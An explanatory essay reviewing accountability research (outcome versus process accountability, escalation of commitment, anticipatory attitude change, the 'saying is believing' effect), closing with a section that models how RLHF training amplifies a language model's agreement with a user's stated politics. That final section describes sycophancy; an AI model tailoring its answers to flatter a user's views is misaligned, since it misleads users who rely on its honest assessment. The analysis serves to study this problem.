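The case for judging people on their reasoning rather than their results is partly that it is fairer and partly that results can be manipulated. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, which hurt the company as a whole. An analyst judged on how her forecasts turn out could similarly volunteer for more of the easy ones.

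But people can fake good reasoning too, by following every step on a checklist while putting most of their effort into looking rigorous. Someone who has to answer for results also has a reason to try methods that aren't on the checklist.

Experiments don't show a general advantage for either outcome or process accountability. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combines nine experiments and finds a difference of 0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differed widely, and about 96% of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce. When the researchers split the experiments by task complexity, outcome accountability did better on complex tasks (by 0.48) and process accountability did better on simple ones (by 0.96).

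I would not rely much on that split. Only three experiments used simple tasks, and the results still varied widely within both groups. The data also seem to contain errors. The paper gives a total of 1,080 participants, but the samples in its list of studies add up to 1,362, and one study is listed with 80 people in the outcome group and none in the process group.

A large forecasting tournament gives better evidence about complex tasks. Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that most earlier experiments used stable tasks in which luck played little part. In their tournament, people predicted real events over many months, and those judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning. People can learn from repeated feedback on their predictions, which students in a single laboratory session don't get. Lerner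 and Tetlock's preference for judging people on their reasoning may therefore apply mainly to one-off judgments.

### What if the audiences disagree?

Someone with two audiences that want opposite things can't please both by adopting a ready-made opinion. She is like a student who has to justify a view to a stranger, except that she knows what the objections will be. If she has to decide, she may look for a compromise by working out when each side's concern should take priority, which is the kind of thinking that earns a high complexity score.

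She may also hand the decision to someone else, delay or leave. Green, Visser and Tetlock studied these easier options alongside such compromises. Which option people choose probably depends partly on what their situation allows. A judge can't hand a case to a colleague just because both parties are angry, but a committee member can propose another meeting.

People who answer to two audiences with conflicting views can also choose one and disappoint the other. Researchers at Accountable Governance, a project at Utrecht University, note that public officials often have to give priority to one of several authorities with a legitimate claim on them. Once an official has chosen, she again has a single audience to satisfy. She probably knows its views and can save effort by agreeing with them.

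Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence analysts who depend entirely on politicians may become afraid to report anything unwelcome. Analysts who answer only to each other may start to write like academics and ignore what policymakers need to know. Tetlock and Mellers don't claim to know the right balance between the two.

### How robust are these effects?

The broadest review so far, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* by Aleksovska et al., found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but the experiments it covers are not very representative of working life. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used mostly students, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. Careful thought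 usually requires more time, but people can also spend that time reading meaning into irrelevant details, such as a student's tennis habit.

The closest recent test of the 1983 murder experiment, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), used a case from public regulation. Participants judged whether the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation was guilty of mismanagement. They read nine facts that pointed to guilt and nine that pointed to innocence, and could not take notes or look back.

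The researchers first tried this with 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Accountability made no difference, apparently because many participants missed the sentence that told them about it. The order of the facts still mattered, but this time participants gave more weight to what they read last. The researchers think this is because participants gave their verdicts immediately, whereas Tetlock's had two minutes to think first.

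The third sample was 85 judges and other legal professionals. This time the researchers made the message stronger and told the accountable group that they would have to explain themselves in person to peers and professors. Accountable participants remembered more facts correctly (p = .008) and made fewer errors (p = .027). If the two groups were about equal in size, these results imply effects of roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. The abstract also says that accountability removed the bias towards recent information, but the results section reports no test of that.

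This result gives some support to the claim that accountability makes people pay attention, and it comes from professionals. The evidence is weaker because the researchers changed both the message and the participants after two unsuccessful attempts. Training also seems to matter at least as much as accountability. In the first two samples, students made twice as many errors as the regulators, and only 8% of students made none, compared with almost half of the regulators.

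The legal professionals were no more likely to connect and weigh the evidence when they expected to explain their verdict. This measure was cruder than integrative complexity, since it mostly separated people who wrote bullet points from people who wrote an argument. But Ploger used a finer scale and political questions, and also found no increase in complexity. The recent evidence that accountable people remember more and make fewer mistakes is therefore better than the evidence that they weigh opposing views more carefully.

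## What do people do after committing themselves in public?

Accountability helped most in these experiments when people learned about it before forming a view. Outside the laboratory, people are often asked for their reasons afterwards, as when a minister has to defend a policy she announced last year or a doctor a diagnosis he has already given.

Tetlock's theory predicts that people who have committed themselves in public will engage in defensive bolstering, putting most of their thought into reasons why they were right. Tetlock told Beck that this makes people more extreme as well as more rigid, which makes sense if each new reason makes their position seem better than it did when they took it.

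In the 1989 experiment, accountable students wrote simpler thoughts if they had already rated the policies. But that doesn't show whether they wanted to look consistent to their partner or to feel consistent themselves.

### Consistency for oneself or for others

The private explanation comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and that they relieve the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. For example, a person who considers herself sensible is uncomfortable thinking that she backed a bad policy. She can't undo her support, so she persuades herself that the policy is a good one, even when she has no audience.

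The rival explanation is impression management. People who have publicly backed a policy may privately suspect that it is bad but want others to think them competent. Brockner (1992) writes that people stick with failing decisions because they are unwilling to admit the waste "to themselves and/or others". Many experiments do not establish whether people are justifying the decision to themselves, to others, or to both.

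If the private explanation is right, people should defend a choice that nobody else knows they made, and should have little interest in defending one that someone else made. If people are managing impressions, they should defend whatever the audience thinks they chose, even if a colleague made the decision. They should also stop when the audience leaves or makes clear that it admires people who change their minds. The best test would therefore vary both who made the decision and who the audience thinks made it.

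Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard ran an early test of private and public commitment in 1955. They asked students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Before hearing those answers, some students wrote down their own on an erasable pad that they wiped clean, an unsigned sheet of paper, or a sheet that they signed and expected to hand in. Students who wrote nothing went along with the wrong answers most often. Those who used the erasable pad did so less often, and those who wrote on paper did so least, whether or not they signed it.

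The result with the erasable pad is evidence that students privately wished to be consistent, because nobody could hold them to an answer they had wiped away. But writing an answer down may also have made students look more carefully at the lines and trust what they saw, which would help them resist the group even without that wish.

The psychologist Charles Kiesler argued in *The Psychology of Commitment* (1971) that committing to a view mainly makes it harder to change. On his account, someone who signs a petition won't necessarily believe in the cause more strongly afterwards. But if she then reads an attack on the cause, she may move further towards it than she would have if she hadn't signed.

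### Putting more money into a failing decision

Most later research on commitment has studied decisions about money. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a decision after learning that it is going badly. Staw started this research with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students decided how to fund a company. Some chose which part of the company to support, while others learned that someone else had chosen. Both groups then found out whether the choice had gone well or badly and decided how much more to invest in that part. Students invested most when they had made the choice themselves and it had gone badly.

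Staw attributed this to self-justification, but the students' original preferences could explain the difference without it. Students who chose a division presumably had reasons for preferring it, and one set of bad results need not outweigh those reasons. Students who inherited the choice might have preferred the other division from the start.

*The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, by Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, describes an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) on pressure from other people. Business students played administrators in a simulation, and the researchers varied whether the administrator's job was secure and how strongly others resisted the policy. When the policy went badly, the administrators who had insecure jobs and faced strong resistance were the most likely to put more resources into it.

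This fits impression management better than dissonance, since job insecurity and a sceptical board mainly make it riskier to admit a mistake to others. It also fits a gamble. An administrator who expects to lose her job if the policy fails gains little by ending it early but might keep her job by continuing, so continuing can make sense for her even if it is bad for her employer.

Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017), in *Pride before the fall*, compared public and private decisions. In one experiment, 108 students chose a car-safety product to develop and learned that its expected market share was 26%, below the company's target of more than 30%. Some had met a small group of other students and expected to justify their decisions to that group. The rest worked alone. On average, students said they were 70% likely to fund the next stage. Those who expected to face a group averaged about three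 points lower than those who worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers repeated this online with 380 people. In the public version, two teammates would read each participant's reasons and could approve a $1.50 bonus. Public and private decisions differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points lower in public to about 4 points higher, so a large overall effect of this kind of audience is unlikely.

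The audience did seem to affect which people continued. Ronay and colleagues gave participants a general-knowledge quiz and asked how sure they were of each answer. Among people who did equally well on the quiz, those who were ten percentage points more confident were about four or five points more willing to continue in public. In private, confidence was not reliably linked to continuing. The difference between public and private was clear in the student experiment (p < .01) but weaker online (p = .08).

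The evidence is mixed for their explanation that confident people care more about their reputation. In the student experiment, confident people in the public group were more likely to think that their product would help their performance evaluation, and this belief partly explained why they continued. But in the online experiment, a direct measure of how much people wanted their teammates' approval did not explain the difference between public and private decisions.

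It also isn't clear that continuing was a mistake. The next stage cost €3.18 million, and the product's expected sales were €24.5 million a year. Missing an internal target for market share doesn't make that a bad investment. An earlier experiment in the same paper was a better test, because participants could compare a €1,000 investment with its expected return, which fell from €1,300 to €1,030 and then to €860. Most of the 105 students were ready to give up a losing investment, even though they all expected to justify their decisions to a group. Their average willingness to invest fell from 76% to 36% and then to 27%.

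A 2012 meta-analysis that Ronay and colleagues quote nevertheless names the desire to save face as a strong force behind escalation. The null results from these experiments don't rule this out, because managers may face a much greater threat to their reputation than students do in a short group discussion.

### Does it help to judge people on how they decided?

Managers who will be judged on a failing project's results have a reason to continue it, because ending it makes the failure final, while continuing leaves some hope of success. If they will instead be judged on how well they decide, they can get credit for responding sensibly to bad news, including by stopping. Process accountability therefore has a plausible advantage over outcome accountability once a decision has started to go wrong.

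In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to the evidence about a losing project. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people on their decision process rather than its outcome. Holding people accountable for outcomes tended to increase their commitment to the losing project.

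Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the findings on accountability. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, they kept their first experiment as close as possible to the original and found no effect of process or outcome accountability. They again found no effect in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger accountability message than the original's, so a weak message is unlikely to explain the failure.

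The failed replication also weakens one of Tetlock and Mellers's arguments about intelligence analysts. They warn that analysts judged on outcomes may defend a bad forecast as basically right and wrong only about the timing, and they cite the 1992 experiment, which had not yet failed to replicate when they wrote. Analysts may well make that excuse, but the experimental evidence that outcome accountability causes it is now poor.

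*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgments on simple tasks, where people can add up the clues one by one. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Judging a failing project is often more like the harder kind of task, because poor sales mean something different if the whole market is shrinking.

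The basic escalation effect is uncertain too. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants instead invested more in the more promising projects. An online atlas of replications lists one other attempt to repeat Staw's study, with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study registered before data collection, reports partial support.

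Ronay and colleagues also gave a version of Staw's task to 121 students who worked alone. The students chose a division, learned that it had lost money, and then gave it an average of €10.52 million of another €20 million, or about half. The experiment can't test the effect of responsibility because it had no comparison group in which someone else had chosen the division, but on average these students didn't strongly favor their earlier choice.

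Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in three experiments that people who searched for information after a bad result did not favour information that supported their decision, contradicting a widely cited study from 1987. This rules out only one way of bolstering a decision, because people could still look at both sides and then interpret what they find in their own favour.

None of these experiments repeats the 1989 test of defensive bolstering. Falling returns give an investor a fairly clear reason to stop, but a student who has stated a view on the death penalty may never get such clear feedback. Public commitment could therefore make people defend an opinion more one-sidedly without making them waste money. The failed replications are mainly a reason not to treat expensive business failures as proof of defensive bolstering.

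### When is it reasonable to hold on to a position?

Sometimes people are right to defend a view they have already stated. Suppose a student has thought about capital punishment for years and her partner asks only whether she is sure. She has learned nothing new, so she has no reason to change her mind. Someone who abandons every position when questioned is no better at reasoning than someone who never changes her mind. This also matters for language models, which may keep or drop an earlier answer. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who stuck to their own judgment usually did better, because the group was wrong.

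In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish the mistake of persisting with a failing project from the mistake of giving up too early on a promising one. Research that counts only the first mistake can make quitting seem wiser than it is.

People also have social reasons to be consistent. Others plan around what someone has promised, and they may not trust her if she changes course often. In research from 1980 that Ronay and colleagues cite, people gave the highest ratings to leaders who had stuck to one course that succeeded. Tetlock pointed out to Beck that observers can call bolstering either rigid or principled, and can call self-criticism either thoughtful or flip-flopping.

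A person can make it easier to tell principle from bolstering by saying in advance what would change her mind. Simonson and Staw's minimum targets do this for a project, since a manager who stops after missing a target is following her own plan. Tetlock and Mellers quote a similar standard for American intelligence analysts, who must either keep their analysis consistent over time or explain what has changed and why. Our student could say that she supports the death penalty only because she thinks it deters murder. If she then sees good evidence that it doesn't and immediately finds another reason, her partner can fairly suspect her of bolstering.

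## Is attitude change before an expected discussion genuine?

In the 1989 experiment, students who wrote down their thoughts while expecting a liberal partner then stated more liberal views. They may have changed their minds, or only what they were prepared to say. Psychologists call this kind of shift anticipatory attitude change, because it happens before the other person makes any argument. They have studied it since the 1960s, mostly by telling people they are about to hear a persuasive message or meet someone who disagrees with them.

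Four tests help to separate a real change from a tactical one:

- The change survives when the experimenter cancels the discussion. (A change that disappears at this point is an elastic shift.)
- It appears in private, in answers that the other person will never see.
- It rests on thought about the issue, so people who have no chance to think do not show it.
- It affects later judgments, such as what people remember about the subject.

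No single test is decisive. Someone may stick to her new answer after the discussion is cancelled only because she doesn't want to contradict what she just wrote, and people can sincerely adopt a view without much thought. Psychologists need such tests because they can observe only what people say and do, whereas researchers studying the same question in language models can also examine the models' internal workings.

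### Looking reasonable or avoiding defeat

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues thought most of these shifts were tactical. In their 1973 experiment, people who expected to discuss an issue with an opponent moved towards the middle of the scale, then moved back when the experimenters cancelled the discussion. The researchers argued that a moderate answer makes a person look open-minded and is easy to defend, so it is useful only while she has someone to impress.

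In 1976 they found that people moved towards their opponent's view if they had little at stake, and away from it if they had a lot. In one experiment they asked high-school girls about issues such as waiting a year after school before marrying, and compared those who found the issue personally important with those who didn't. In another, students considered a university policy that would take effect either immediately or years later.

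William McGuire and Susan Millman proposed a different explanation in 1965. Someone who expects a very persuasive message may worry that she will give in and feel gullible. If she moves towards the speaker's position first, the message has less left to change, and she can tell herself that she more or less agreed all along. On this account, she shifts to protect her opinion of herself, so she should do it even if nobody is watching.

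The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the opponent's position is usually on the far side of the scale. A person who moves towards the middle is then also moving towards her opponent. But the explanations differ on who should shift and when:

- To agree early, a person has to know or guess the other side's position. To choose the middle, she needs to know only the topic.
- If she fears being persuaded, she should shift most before an expert or a message with a reputation for winning people over. If she wants to look reasonable, she should shift most before someone she will actually meet.

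In *Self-esteem and consistency as determinants of anticipatory opinion change* (1970), Cooper and Jones reported two experiments that supported the self-esteem account over one based on consistency. They concluded that a warning would not change people's opinions in advance if the setting gave them no reason to think about their self-esteem.

### What the combined experiments show

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the experiments in which researchers warned people of a message they would disagree with, then asked for their opinions before delivering the message. Such warnings differ from accountability because, in most of the experiments, people expected to listen and then fill in a private questionnaire, without anyone asking for their reasons.

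Positive numbers in the table are shifts towards the other side's position, in standard deviations (d).

| Situation | Average shift (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Message still to come | 0.37 | 20 |
| Message cancelled | 0.08 | 7 |
| Message from an expert | 0.71 | 12 |
| Message from a peer | -0.04 | 3 |
| Opinions to be given privately | 0.40 | 16 |
| Opinions to be discussed or defended | -0.14 | 2 |
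| People listed their thoughts first | -0.02 | 4 |
| Another task distracted people first | 0.60 | 2 |
| People knew the topic but not the position | 0.11 | 3 |

The overall shift of 0.37 is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.46. It is smaller than the 1989 experiment's shifts averaged over four issues, and closer to that experiment's shift on one typical issue.

Wood and Quinn think the pattern favours McGuire and Millman's account. People shifted a lot before experts and hardly at all before peers, as we would expect if they feared being persuaded. They also shifted more when they learned that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88) than when only the experimenter vouched for it (0.34).

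In two of the studies, some people learned about the message without expecting to hear it, and their opinions did not change significantly. In one of these studies, they knew that the speaker was an expert and that the message was highly persuasive. If the simpler explanation were right, and people shifted only because they sensibly treated an expert's opinion as evidence, these people should have shifted as well.

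People who knew only the topic could have moved to the middle but on average barely did, which counts against moderation. However, the three studies were small, and the confidence interval runs from -0.25 to 0.46, which includes the overall average. Wood and Quinn also left out experiments in which people expected to state their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know, and an earlier review of five such studies found that people did moderate.

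Another result fits neither explanation. In four studies, people expected a message that took their side but was more extreme than their own view. If they were agreeing with the message in advance, their views should have become more extreme, and if they were moderating, their views should have moved toward the middle. Their views did not shift reliably in either direction (-0.10).

McGuire and Millman also expected less early agreement on factual questions, because people need not feel gullible for accepting facts. Instead, the shift was larger on factual questions (0.78) than on matters of opinion (0.30). However, the experiments on factual questions mostly used expert speakers, so the type of question may not explain the difference.

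Few of the experiments measured people's motives, so Wood and Quinn, like the original researchers, had to infer from the pattern of shifts that people felt gullible.

### Do people shift less when someone is watching?

The difference between private and public answers appears to refute the idea that people shift their views to impress others. People who expected to answer privately shifted by 0.40, while those who expected a discussion moved slightly in the opposite direction.

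This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the public average comes from only two studies. Judging from the individual results, they appear to be Cialdini's first 1976 experiment and a 1977 experiment by Richard Petty, whose shifts of -0.02 and -0.27 average to -0.14. Petty's topic had immediate consequences for his participants, and about half of Cialdini's participants considered theirs important. Since people resist more on issues that matter to them, the topics may explain the result better than the expected discussion does.

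The same two studies account for most of the figure for peers. The third study, Cialdini's 1973 experiment, used a less important issue and had a shift of 0.19, so people may well move towards a peer on unimportant topics.

Two other experiments allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers varied within the same study whether people expected to discuss their opinions. On topics that were unimportant to them, participants who expected a discussion shifted by 0.87, and those who expected to answer privately shifted by 0.29. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .08), but it was large and in the direction Cialdini would predict. Wood and Quinn accept that people in these conditions, which come closest to those of the 1989 experiment, were probably trying to make a good impression.

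### Do people go back when the discussion is off?

After the expected message was cancelled, the average shift was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence that anticipatory shifts are elastic, but the average combines quite different results. In six of the seven studies, other participants gave their opinions while still expecting the message, so the two groups can be compared directly.

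| Experiment | Other side | Shift, message expected | Shift, message cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues (1973) | Peer | 0.19 | -0.15 |
| Cialdini and colleagues (1976) | Peer | -0.02 | -0.15 |
| Petty (1977) | Peer | -0.27 | -0.36 |
| McFarland and colleagues (1984) | Expert | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Hass and Mann (1976), first | Expert | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Hass and Mann (1976), second | Expert | 1.16 | 0.57 |

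The experiments with peers say little about elasticity, because two of them had no shift towards the peer to begin with. In the third, from 1973, the shift disappeared, but it was small. (For several studies, including Cialdini's, Wood and Quinn used a cautious method of calculation, and the true effects could be up to 40% larger.)

In Hass and Mann's experiments, about half of a very large shift remained after the cancellation. Each comparison group had only 14 or 15 people, so the remaining shifts could be due to chance. But they could also mean that people who expect to hear from an expert partly change their minds.

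The seventh study, by McGuire and Millman, had a shift of 0.24. In their table, Wood and Quinn list it among the studies in which the message was cancelled, but elsewhere they describe its shift as occurring before a message that people then received. Without this study, the average shift after cancellation would be almost exactly zero.

People's opinions after hearing the message are harder to interpret. In McGuire and Millman's experiment, people who had been warned ended up with the same opinions as people who heard the message without a warning. Wood and Quinn take this to mean that the warned group's early agreement did not last. It could also have lasted while the unwarned group caught up after hearing the same arguments.

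Across 17 studies, people warned about a message were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded by it than people who weren't warned. On important topics, the difference was 0.92. A warning can therefore make people agree slightly with a message before they receive it and resist it when they do, which suggests that the early agreement isn't a firm new belief.

### The conflict with the 1989 experiment

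Wood and Quinn describe early agreement as superficial. People still shifted when another task kept them from thinking about the issue, and on average they did not shift when they had to list their thoughts. In the 1989 experiment, by contrast, students shifted towards their partner only if they had listed their thoughts first.

The conflict may arise partly because the averages are based on few studies. About four-fifths of the weight in the thought-listing average comes from Wu (1984), where people barely shifted (-0.07). In a small study by Mays (1975), people shifted by 0.61 with no extra task, 0.96 when distracted and 1.17 when they listed their thoughts. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that thinking removes the shift.

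Petty's experiment supports the claim better. People moved away from the other side when they weren't distracted (-0.27) and towards it when they were (0.34). They apparently needed time to think of reasons to resist.

Tetlock's 1983 experiment is also one of the four thought-listing studies. Its shift was -0.41, away from the audience. This is surprising because Psych Safety's summary of the experiment describes shifts towards known audiences. But the figure compares two groups of only 12 people, and its confidence interval runs from -1.22 to 0.40, so the true shift could be in either direction.

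People may also think differently depending on what they are preparing for. Those who expect a speaker to try to persuade them will probably look for counterarguments, while those who have to explain their views to a partner may imagine the partner's side of the issue, as Tetlock and colleagues suspected the students in the 1989 study did.

*Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) describes an experiment in which Lundgren and Prislin (1998) gave people different goals and let them choose which arguments to read about an issue. People who wanted to be accurate read both sides, had balanced thoughts and stated fairly neutral opinions. People who wanted to make a good impression on a partner chose arguments on the partner's side, had thoughts that favoured it and stated opinions close to the partner's. People who wanted to defend their own position read arguments for it and became more extreme. The direction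 of people's thoughts partly explained the direction of their opinions.

On this reading, listing thoughts strengthens whichever goal a person already has. The 1989 students expected a conversation, which many of them apparently found more enjoyable than threatening, so they tended to list thoughts that leaned towards their partner's politics. People who expect a persuasive attack on something they care about will tend to list thoughts against the attack.

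This still doesn't explain why the 1989 students barely shifted when they rated the policies first. That fits the average for peers (-0.04), but based on the experiments where people expected to discuss an unimportant topic, we would expect a large immediate shift. Perhaps the death penalty and university tuition mattered too much to these students for them to shift without thinking first. A better test would compare people who expect to hear an argument with people who expect to justify themselves, and vary within each group whether they list thoughts, do another task or answer at once.

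Lundgren and Prislin also asked people for their opinions again in private. Those who had wanted to impress their partner kept the opinions they had given him, and Wood reports the same result from a 1996 experiment by Chen, Shechter and Chaiken. Cialdini's shifts, by contrast, disappeared once the reason for them was gone. The people who wanted to impress a partner may have kept their opinions because they had read and thought about congenial arguments, which they still remembered after the partner no longer mattered. If so, the 1989 shifts may have been more durable than Cialdini's, but Tetlock and colleagues did not test this by cancelling the conversation and asking again.

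### Why a private answer is weak evidence

The second test assumes that people stop responding to others once they are alone, but Wood argues that this is often wrong. In 97 line-judging studies like Deutsch and Gerard's, people conformed no more in public than in private.

An imagined audience can also influence the views people report. In a 1987 experiment by Baldwin and Holmes, women first thought about two older relatives. Later, in what they took to be an unrelated study, they read sexually explicit material and reported not liking it much. Thinking about the relatives was apparently enough to influence the women's ratings, even though the relatives would never see them.

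A private answer may also match a public one because giving the public answer changed what the person believes. Kassin and Kiechel (1996) falsely accused people of doing something careless while typing data into a computer. Those who had been typing fast couldn't be sure they were innocent, and they confessed when a witness supported the accusation. More than half later said in another conversation that they had done it, and over a third invented details to support the story. These confessions were sincere in that people believed them, but the pressure to confess had produced the belief.

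### When saying becomes believing

E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes found a milder version of this in 1978, which they called the "saying is believing" effect. People read an essay about a man whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad, for example as adventurous or reckless. They then wrote a description of him for someone who had to work out who he was. Before writing, they learned whether this reader liked or disliked him.

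People who had read an essay about a man described him more favourably when writing for a reader who liked him. They also remembered the essay as more favourable, even when they were first asked to recall it two weeks later. This memory bias did not appear in people who expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the reader's opinion was not enough to cause it.

This effect clearly passes the test of affecting later judgment. It also concerns people's memory of the facts. They have less reason to tailor what they recall than a stated opinion, because the experimenter asks for the original wording and the reader is no longer involved.

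Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested whether writing a slanted description is enough to bias the writer's memory. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne described a man called Michael to a reader called Armin, who either liked or disliked him. Ten minutes later, the students learned whether Armin had recognised Michael from their description. They then recalled the original essay about Michael as exactly as they could, and coders scored how favourable each version was, from -5 to 5.

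Among students who heard that Armin had succeeded, the average score was 0.84 if Armin liked Michael and -0.63 if he didn't, a very large effect (d = 1.23). Among those who heard that Armin had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, respectively. Both groups had slanted their descriptions before they heard the result, so the slant alone can't explain the difference in memory.

In the second experiment, Armin was either a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser. The 66 participants adjusted their descriptions to suit him in both cases, but their memories were reliably biased only when he was a fellow student. The more participants trusted his judgment of other people, the more biased their memories were.

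The researchers explain these results with the theory of shared reality, which holds that people treat an impression as true when they feel they share it with someone whose judgment they trust. On this account, two students can say the same agreeable thing to Armin, and one may come to believe it while the other is only being polite. This is a better way to think about attitude shifts than assuming each one is either tactical or genuine from the start.

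The evidence for trust is only moderately strong. Each combination of conditions had about sixteen students, and the two key differences had p-values of roughly .02 and .04. The test of whether trust explained the effect of the reader's group was not quite significant (p = .09). A third experiment, which varied both the feedback and the reader's group, gave similar results.

Other researchers disagree somewhat about where the reader's identity matters. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, people adjusted their descriptions only for a reader they considered a desirable partner, whereas the Cologne students also adjusted theirs for the hairdresser. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) extended the experiment to larger audiences. People tailored their messages when they trusted the audience and saw it as a unified group,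 and their own impressions later shifted in the same direction.

### Has the effect held up?

Several researchers have found the memory bias since 1978, though Higgins and his collaborators ran many of the experiments. In *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, Yin and Liu (2025) tested for the bias independently with students at a university in Tianjin. Each student described one person by typing online and another face to face. The listener worked for the researchers and could nod or frown but not give information.

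The students' descriptions and memories both leaned towards the listener's opinion. The test statistics imply a d of about 5.5 for the effect on memory, compared with about 1.2 in Cologne. An effect so much larger than earlier ones calls for caution. The researchers also excluded 10 of their 80 participants who were suspicious of the experiment, and these may have been the people least likely to show the effect.

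In Yin and Liu's study, students' memories of a person were about 1.4 points more favourable face to face than online when the listener liked that person, and about 1.3 points more favourable when he didn't. The difference between the two kinds of listener was nearly four points in both settings. Meeting face to face seems to have made students kinder in general without changing how much they followed the listener. This explanation is simpler than Yin and Liu's conclusion that typing online makes people lean further towards a negative listener, while talking face to face makes them lean further towards a positive one.

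Cognitive dissonance could also turn statements into beliefs, but the evidence for this explanation has weakened. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) discusses a failed attempt to replicate one of the main kinds of dissonance experiment, but agrees that it does not disprove the theory.

People can sometimes correct for their own tailoring. In a 2002 experiment, Alexander Todorov explicitly told some participants to describe the person in a way that suited the reader. This removed the bias from their later impressions of him, presumably because they knew why they had written what they did. Their memories of the original information were still biased.

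These experiments suggest that a student who adjusts her view for a partner she trusts may come to believe what she said. But she probably already has some opinion on the death penalty, whereas the participants in Cologne had no opinion of Michael until they read about him.

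## Why would training on human ratings make a model agree with its user?

A language model may agree with its user because its training rewarded agreement. On the usual account, raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model learns this preference. Further training then makes agreeable answers much more common than the raters' slight preference would suggest.

### From raters' choices to a reward

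*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes one common procedure, in which a model writes four to nine answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Raters also apply the developer's written rules about what makes an answer good.

The reward model turns these comparisons into scores. In a widely used version, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

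P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer A. If A scores 0.4 higher, the chance is about 60%. So if raters choose the agreeable answer in 60 out of 100 comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the reward model will learn to score the agreeable answer about 0.4 higher.

### How training enlarges a small preference

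Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. They usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, since otherwise the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard form of this trade-off. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance between the new model's probabilities and the original model's, where the distance is a standard measure called KL divergence. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of this penalty.) The best solution has a simple form:

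new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 100%. A small β means a weak penalty, which lets the reward change the model more.

Suppose a model, before this training, gives a conservative answer about the death penalty 40% of the time and a liberal one 60% of the time, whoever is asking. The reward model scores answers 0.4 higher when they match the user's politics, and β is 0.2. Since exp(0.4 / 0.2) is about 7.4, training multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 7.4.

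If the user says she votes conservative, the conservative answer has a weight of 0.4 × 7.4, or 2.96, and the liberal answer keeps its weight of 0.6. The chance of a conservative answer is then 2.96 / 3.56, or about 83%. If she says she is liberal, the liberal answer gets the bonus instead, and the chance of a conservative answer falls to about 8%. The chance differs by 75 percentage points between the two users, even though the preference decided only 60 out of 100 comparisons.

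These numbers are invented, and the size of the gap depends heavily on β. If β were 1, the model with the same bonus would give a conservative answer to the conservative user 50% of the time and to the liberal user 31% of the time.

The effect also depends on how sure the original model was. If it gave an answer only 1% of the time, the bonus in the example would raise that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the original model is confident regardless of what the user believes. Training can therefore increase agreement most on questions that the original model might answer either way, which probably include many political ones.

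The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. The average bonus can also be misleading when the penalty is weak. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can then increase agreement, even if agreeable answers score lower on average.

### What if the user's views are hidden?

Without a cue about the user, the reward model can't favor the answer that matches the user's views, but the raters still have their own opinions. Suppose 70% of raters are liberal, 30% are conservative, and each gives a bonus of 0.4 to the answer they agree with. The liberal answer then has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, and the conservative answer has an expected reward of 0.12.

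| What the conversation reveals | Reward for conservative answer | Reward for liberal answer | Chance of conservative answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is conservative | 0.40 | 0 | 83% |
| The user is liberal | 0 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Nothing about the user | 0.12 | 0.28 | 23% |

(Averaging the bonuses is a simplification, but a reward model fitted to all of these raters' choices together would learn almost the same difference between the two answers.)

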